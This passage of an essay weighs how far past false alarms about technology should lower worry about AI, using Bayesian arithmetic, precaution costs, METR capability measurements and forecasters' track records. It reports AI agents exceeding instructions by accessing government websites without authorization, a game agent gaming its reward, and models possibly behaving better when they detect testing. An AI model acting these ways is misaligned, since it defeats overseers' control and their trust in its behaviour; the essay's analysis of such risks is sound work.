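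Several alarms are stronger evidence than one only if the people raising them reached their views separately. In the more discriminating world, a second independent alarm would raise the chance of harm from 25 to 50 percent, but it would stay at 25 percent if the second critic merely repeated the first. A thousand signatures on an open letter, or a thousand shares of one clipping, are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements.

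Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting estimate of danger. With a likelihood ratio of 3, an alarm raises an estimate of 1 percent to about 3 percent, and one of 50 percent to 75 percent. Two people can therefore disagree about the danger because they started from different estimates, even if they agree on how strong the alarm is as evidence.

### Failed warnings from the same person

A record of false alarms can also be a reason to trust a particular person less, by an amount that depends on how confident the warnings were. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about the chance that Russia will use a tactical nuclear weapon each time the West supplies Ukraine with a new type of weapon. The first theory is that the chance is 2 percent, and the second is that it is zero. If you start out thinking the theories equally likely, and three new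 types of weapon arrive without a nuclear attack, you should still give the first theory a probability of 48.5 percent. If its figure had been 90 percent instead of 2, that probability would now be about 0.1 percent.

Ehrlich sounded nearly certain of famine, so he should lose most of his credibility as a forecaster for being wrong. Someone who gives each new generation of AI models a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster should lose very little after three generations without one. About 35 disaster-free generations would halve the odds that this person is right, which supports part of Mueller's complaint about such forecasts.

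### Two histories, one archive

As an invented example of selection, suppose a country has two possible histories, each with 100 alarms about new technology. Five of the alarms came true in the first history and 40 in the second. A curator fills an archive with the 30 false alarms that have the best headlines. The first history has 95 false alarms to choose from and the second has 60, so the archive would contain 30 false alarms whether 5% or 40% of all alarms came true.

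A reader can't tell from this archive which of the two histories produced it, because the curator would have printed 30 false alarms either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who thought the histories equally likely before reading the archive should still think so afterward.

If the curator had instead drawn the 30 alarms at random, the chance that all of them would be false is about 16 percent in the jumpy history and about one in 250 million in the careful one. The same clippings would then be overwhelming evidence that the country was jumpy. Astral Codex Ten made the same point without the arithmetic in the comparison with Russian tanks.

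A bigger archive doesn't help much. If a curator printed 61 false alarms, that would rule out the careful history, which has only 60, but a reader would have to know that there were 100 alarms in total to work this out. Nobody knows the total for real history, and the Pessimists Archive has no stated selection rule, so nobody can calculate how probable its contents would be under different histories.

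### Thirty alarms drawn at random

In the last invented example, a researcher draws 30 alarms at random from a full list of past ones and finds that all 30 were false. This is real evidence that alarms are usually false, but the list could still include some sound ones. If 5 percent of the list were sound, the chance of drawing 30 false alarms would be about 21 percent. If 10 percent were sound, it would be about 4 percent.

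By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the rate that would give such a result only 5 percent of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect that doctors are looking for:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here *n* is the number of patients, or in this case alarms. For 30 alarms the limit is about 9.5 percent, so 30 false alarms in a row are compatible with nearly one alarm in ten being right. Bringing the limit below 1 percent would take about 300 false alarms in a row, and bringing it below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Carter and Woolson warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects.

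The researcher could make a single best guess with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of sound alarms and two to the total. That gives 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The rule assumes that every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the draw. The result is consistent with the 9.5 percent figure, which is the highest rate that the sample leaves reasonably open, because 3 percent is an average over all the possible rates.

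A person who had put the danger at 10 percent could reasonably lower that to about 3 percent on this evidence, though a curated archive could never justify such a reduction. The fact that people panic about everything is no reason to go lower, because the 3 percent already allows for it. If an engineer then found a fault ten times as probable in a dangerous machine as in a safe one, the estimate would rise to about 24 percent. These figures assume an unbroken run of false alarms, but in the closest thing to a real sample, Mazur's 31 health warnings, 18 were sound.

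### Does the new case resemble the sample?

Both figures are calculated as if the new alarm were picked at random from the same list as the other 30. Random selection makes those 30 representative of the list, but the new technology did not come from it. In the example of American deaths, 0.9 percent was the right figure for an American picked at random, but about nine times too low for one over 75. If a new technology differs from the old ones in a way that affects how dangerous it is, the old rate may be wrong by as much, in either direction.

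Counting past cases is most useful to people who know little about what causes them. Laplace calculated that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the odds were about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who knew what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

The kind of harm matters as well. Many mistaken fears about posture and morals are a good reason to doubt the next one, but they have little bearing on a warning of mass deaths. Suppose that 27 of the 30 false alarms were about posture, manners or morals, and only three were about deaths on a large scale. For those three alone, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent, which is almost no information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that specialists in drug safety can similarly calculate the limit for each age group or sex,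 as well as for all patients together.

Counting past false alarms also requires judging whether each one was false. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to old technologies, because slow, inconspicuous harm like that from leaded petrol is easy to miss.

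### The price of each mistake

Whether to take a precaution depends on the burden it would impose as well as on the estimated danger. Roughly, a precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm multiplied by the harm it would prevent is greater than that burden. A small risk can therefore justify a light precaution, and a fairly large risk may not justify a very burdensome one.

In 1976, President Ford's government set aside $135 million for a swine flu vaccine, according to Hansen and Tickner. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent. If it could prevent only half the loss, the chance had to be above about 7 percent. Experts had reason to think it was higher than that, because as far as they knew, every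 new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic.

The calculation leaves out the injuries and lawsuits that followed, as well as a cheaper option. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have spared the people it injured in 1976, but many more people could have died if the epidemic had come.

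A history of false alarms matters most when the estimate of danger is close to the threshold that justifies a precaution. Lowering the estimate from 10 percent to 3 percent changes the decision if the precaution is justified only above 5 percent, but not if it is justified above 1 percent.

Thierer argues against taking precautions too readily. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called extreme precaution "trial without error". If people may not act until they know the outcome, they can never act, and they go on living with dangers that a new invention might have removed. Thierer also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that a rule against one risk can create another.

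One of his examples is Gmail, which Google introduced in 2004 with a gigabyte of storage, when the leading rival offered less than ten megabytes. Google paid for this by matching advertisements to the words in people's messages, and some privacy campaigners wanted to ban the practice. By 2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail. A ban would have taken away a service that many people wanted, though its popularity doesn't prove that the campaigners were wrong about privacy. The loss can be more serious. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs that make people ill, and those who fell ill in the meantime had no way of knowing that caution was partly to blame.

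Thierer prefers to let people experiment and adapt, but accepts that a ban may be right in extreme cases, such as private ownership of uranium. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that false alarms are more common than missed dangers but less important. That is plausible for disasters, though a false alarm about a vaccine or medicine can also kill.

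A cheap precaution that stops short of a ban can make sense even if the fear behind it is exaggerated. In the 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites in bacon could form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, so banning them might have done more harm than good. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. The remedy was cheap, and Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these chemicals.

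### What would it cost to delay AI?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying AI is harmful. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superhumanly capable AI might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die if they wait too long for an operation, but who might be killed immediately by the operation itself.

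His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if AI kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching such an AI would then increase their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33 percent, which is still much higher than most people would accept.

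The calculation counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version on the forum LessWrong, objected that it was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated question and didn't endorse this standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the position abhorrent in present circumstances.

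How much people would lose by waiting is also disputed, and old newspapers can't settle the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI will massively accelerate growth only if it takes over from people, because human decisions would otherwise hold growth back. On that assumption, people can't have the largest benefits without accepting the largest risk. Bostrom, by contrast, assumes that a successful launch would bring enormous benefits to the people alive at the time.

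Delaying a launch is also an option, besides launching now or never. When Bostrom allows for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, the best choice in his model is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. The best wait is short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

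*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier pauses with later ones. In a later pause, stronger models can make safety research more productive, and the findings have less time to go out of date. In one version of the comparison, half of the safety knowledge survives each unit of progress in capability, so an eighth would remain after three. But a developer who waits for better research conditions has less protection against whatever goes wrong before then.

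## How similar is AI to the technologies in the archive?

A parent's worry that a chatbot does the homework has little in common with an engineer's worry about losing control of a machine, except that both are about AI. Some fears about AI closely resemble those in the old clippings, while others have hardly any close parallels there. It helps to compare them by asking who gives the warning, how the harm would happen, whether people could correct a mistake, and whether the technology acts without a person operating it.

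| Fear about AI | Closest older case | Who gives the warning | Could people correct a mistake? | Must the AI act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn less | Calculators | Teachers, parents, some researchers | Yes, within a school year or so | No |
| People withdraw from each other | The Walkman | Columnists, psychologists | Mostly, by using it less | No, though it replies |
| Workers lose their jobs | Shearing frames and power looms | Workers, economists, AI executives | Partly, and too late for some | Yes, to replace whole jobs |
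| Criminals get expert help | Nuclear weapons | Microbiologists, security researchers, AI companies | Not once a disease is spreading | No |
| People lose control of AI | Wiener's machines and "grey goo" | AI researchers, including some who build it | Perhaps not | Yes |

### Homework, company, jobs and weapons

Worries about AI and homework are similar to earlier worries about calculators. In both cases a cheap tool can do the exercise for pupils, and schools can check whether they have learned less by giving them an exam without it. The Turkish experiment with chatbots had a worse result than most calculator studies, but it also tested a version of the chatbot that largely removed the harm. Schools that make the wrong rules can change them the following term.

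Borretti (2026), a programmer who used to be optimistic about AI, rejects the comparison in *The Education of a Doomer*. Borretti argues that once a machine does the writing, there is no higher activity to move on to, because "writing is thinking". That is a good point about essays, where working out the argument is most of the exercise, but Borretti offers no measurements. The fear that giving up writing will weaken the mind also resembles Socrates' fear that writing itself would weaken it. Both could be right, since people tend to lose abilities they stop practising.

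The Walkman is the nearest case for the fear that chatbots will distract or isolate people. Any harm would build up slowly, and most users can stop. But the Walkman is only a rough guide, because it didn't give advice, and people treat chatbots as authorities. Borretti asks what major decision anyone has lately made without consulting an AI, and complains that people now answer each other online with screenshots of ChatGPT.

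Past cases are less useful for judging how AI will affect jobs. Borretti once took comfort from the fact that people have automated 99 percent of the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment. The displaced workers, or their children, found work that machines couldn't do. A reader of Transformer, a newsletter about AI, replies that this depended on new industries that needed people, and that AI can now do the work in those industries too. If that is true, the long record of recoveries is much weaker evidence that workers will recover again, because new industries would no longer need them. Whether it is true depends on what AI can do, and there is better evidence about that than the history of earlier machines.

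The archive's clippings include no close parallel to the fear that AI will give criminals expert help. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman recalls the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and had also tried, unsuccessfully, to obtain Ebola. Bregman fears that a chatbot could supply what such a group lacks, and cites a test in which ChatGPT outscored 94 percent of virologists on laboratory protocols in their field. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, however, and the cult failed despite having money and trained scientists, which suggests that knowledge was not its only problem. Still, the warning describes a specific way harm could occur, and some of the people giving it are specialists. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, was so shaken by its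 answers that he had to go for a walk.

### Other experts who said their machines were different

Malo Bourgon, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he agreed many people who warned about past technologies were wrong (transcript on openparliament.ca). But he pointed out that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and that people treat them very differently from the internet. He called powerful general AI "different in kind" because it could automate automation itself.

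The fear of losing control of computers is about as old as computers. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, the columnist Kitson (2026) recalls that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as "the controlled monster" and warned that they might become "the monster in control". Kitson lists this fear among the overblown panics, along with grey goo.

Grey goo is a much better example for sceptics than bicycle face. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines small enough to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularised the idea in *Wired* in 2000.

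These people understood the technology and explained how machines acting on their own would cause harm that nobody could undo. The fear of losing control of AI has all the same features, so none of them is enough to show that a warning is sound. Some people, including Yudkowsky, held both fears.

Grey goo required machines that did not exist. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that no device could place atoms one by one as Drexler imagined, partly because the atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. By 2004 Drexler was saying that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and today almost nobody thinks such an accident is feasible. Drexler has since become fairly moderate about AI too, and thinks the first very intelligent systems probably won't be agents with goals of their own.

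### Did Wiener's warnings fail?

The Pessimists Archive says that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true. But Wiener's warning about control was conditional. He said Butler's catastrophe would come nearer "if the machines become more and more efficient" and operate at a higher level. In 1960, one of the most impressive programs played draughts. Sixty years without a catastrophe don't prove Wiener wrong if the machines of those years weren't capable enough to test his warning.

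However, this defence also applies to the warning about grey goo. Nobody has built the self-copying machines, so nobody has shown that they would be safe. A conditional warning can go unrefuted forever if its condition is never met, and a critic may reasonably decline to worry until the condition looks close to being met. The timing can still be proved wrong if the author gives a date, as happened with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

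In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted that the new machines would come into their own within ten to twenty years and cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". This forecast had failed by 1970, when about 5 percent of American workers were unemployed, compared with about a quarter at the worst point of the Depression.

His warning about machines that obey too literally could come true with much less capable machines, and on a small scale it already has. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

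Wiener's prediction about jobs did not come true on the schedule he gave. He was right, to a modest extent, that machines would obey instructions literally. His warning about control remains untested. Researchers can now measure whether AI is approaching the condition he set, and if it is, the warning matters much more today than it did in 1960.

### Evidence from late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same work. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Bregman, the longest horizon was 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for research on AI are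 growing fast and getting harder to measure.

Other researchers have checked METR's method. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked on METR's chart.

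METR's measurements bear on the fears about jobs and control, and hardly at all on the one about homework. Grey goo and Wiener's forecast about jobs came to nothing because the machines couldn't do what people feared. Alarms that failed for that reason are a poor guide to machines that are no longer weak. METR's results remove one common reason for a false alarm, but they don't show that capable machines will do harm.

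They also leave out much ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios suggest that OpenAI's models can do only about 12 minutes of real research work at that reliability.

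Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's models can do reliably grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This unreliability eases worries about employment, because somebody still has to check the work, but it does less to ease worries about control, which include the risk that a system usually succeeds and sometimes does something unexpected.

There is now also some direct evidence for Bourgon's claim about automating automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to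 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but they made little use of the technologies in the archive's menu, such as bicycles, pagers and saxophones, to develop the next versions of those technologies.

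OpenAI's pause in training in September bears most directly on the fear of losing control. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containing models in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) during research and monitoring them closely when its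 own staff use them.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter those websites, which counts against Arthur Samuel's claim that machines give out only what people put in. In this respect AI clearly differs from the archive's usual cases, such as the Walkman, which could not act on its own. But an agent that oversteps its permissions to finish a job is still very different from one that takes power from people. OpenAI also noticed the problem and paused to add safeguards, much as the French unlocked their railway carriages, though OpenAI apparently acted before anyone died. The episode is good evidence that AI systems can act against instructions, and some evidence that people can still correct them. Jerry Kaplan discusses these incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and thinks the real risks lie elsewhere.

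Some people distrust any warning from an AI company. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, finds it ridiculous that a word from an executive whose company is about to sell shares can change the whole world's conversation, and sensibly advises asking who gains if people believe it. But OpenAI's delay is harder to explain as marketing than a frightening interview would be, because holding back a finished product costs money.

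Even a very capable AI might change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still tools. They object to treating AI as a separate species. Their comparison is far better than the one to the umbrella, because it allows for large effects and real harm. It fits the evidence on jobs and learning fairly well. It fits the agents that broke into government websites less well, because they exceeded their instructions, which electricity can't do.

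### Bregman's two groups of experts

In November 2026, *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) proposed a different kind of track record, that of experts on AI. Bregman describes one group of experts who sound reasonable, call AI a con or a bubble, and have been wrong about it for over a decade, and another who sound insane and have been right for as long. Bregman thinks we should listen to the second group, some of whom expect a catastrophe.

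The main example of a failed sceptic is Ed Zitron, a writer who called generative AI a dead end that had peaked in 2024. Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, and Bregman says all but one were wrong. The main example of a successful forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 he predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman says events are running five months ahead of the scenario.

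This is much more relevant than a record of fears about bicycles, because the predictions concern AI and came from people whose judgement we now have to assess. But Bregman's examples have the same weakness as the archive's. Kokotajlo is well known partly because he was right, and if enough people guess about the future, one of them will do well. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited sceptic, which is fairer than choosing him for his mistakes, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research Bregman cites, found that famous experts tend to forecast worse than obscure ones. Someone known for accurate forecasts will therefore usually beat a famous pundit, whichever side each is on.

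A count that begins in 2015 also makes the people who worry about AI look better than a longer one would, because it leaves out grey goo and the Extropians, a circle of 1990s futurists whose discussions Yudkowsky joined. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, makes an argument similar to Bregman's but admits that the Extropians forecast very badly. In 2022 Luu examined predictions by futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that they were generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning.

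AI progress hasn't always kept pace with the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025 tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's new results for GPT-5, which could do tasks of about 25 minutes with 80 percent reliability. One reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Another noted that the scenario had predicted a score of 85 percent on a coding test by the end of the month, when the best model had 75 percent. Bregman's claim of a five-month lead relies on later evidence about the speed of research at Anthropic. The scenario can look early or late depending on which of its predictions someone checks, and when.

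Other careful forecasters have expected too little progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since its uncertainty range was about 5 to 66 hours.

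A larger problem is that neither forecaster's record is much evidence about whether AI will be dangerous. Kokotajlo was right about what AI can do and how many people use it. Zitron was wrong mostly about the same kinds of things, and his failed predictions resemble the archive's 1987 headline about computing as a fading fad. On harm, Bregman's own earlier essay accepts that the critics were right about biased training data, machine-written junk on the web and the enormous use of energy. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take seriously his forecast that AI will soon do most AI research, but his forecast that it will then turn on people needs separate support.

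A fair test of Bregman's claim would include everyone who published dated forecasts about AI in a given year, even obscure people, and score their predictions about ability separately from those about harm. Matthews, a former journalist who dismissed the danger in 2015, draws a more modest lesson than Bregman. He still doubts the wildest forecasts but now listens to the reasons for them.

### What would favour the sceptics?

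Another year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against warnings of a small yearly risk. Slower progress would be stronger evidence for the sceptics. If METR's doubling time lengthened over several generations of models, or if AI could still do only a quarter of an hour of reliable research work at the end of 2027, the forecasts of runaway progress would look badly wrong. The sceptics' case would also be stronger if Anthropic published the evidence it redacted and outsiders found that extra chips and staff explained most of the speed-up.

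On control, sceptics need results from independent testers who try hard to make models exceed their permissions. It would be very reassuring if more capable models did so less often, and if they obeyed an order to stop mid-task even when they could get round it. A fall in the incidents that companies report would be less convincing, since a capable model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

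The other fears need different evidence. Researchers could ask beginners to do harmless laboratory work, half with a chatbot and half with only a search engine. If the two groups did equally well, there would be much less reason to fear that chatbots will give criminals expert help. Steady hiring in the occupations where AI is most capable, several years after employers adopted it, would count against the fear of mass unemployment. The best evidence against the fear about schools would come from more experiments like the one in Turkey, lasting years instead of weeks, if pupils who had used chatbots did as well as the others once they had to work alone.
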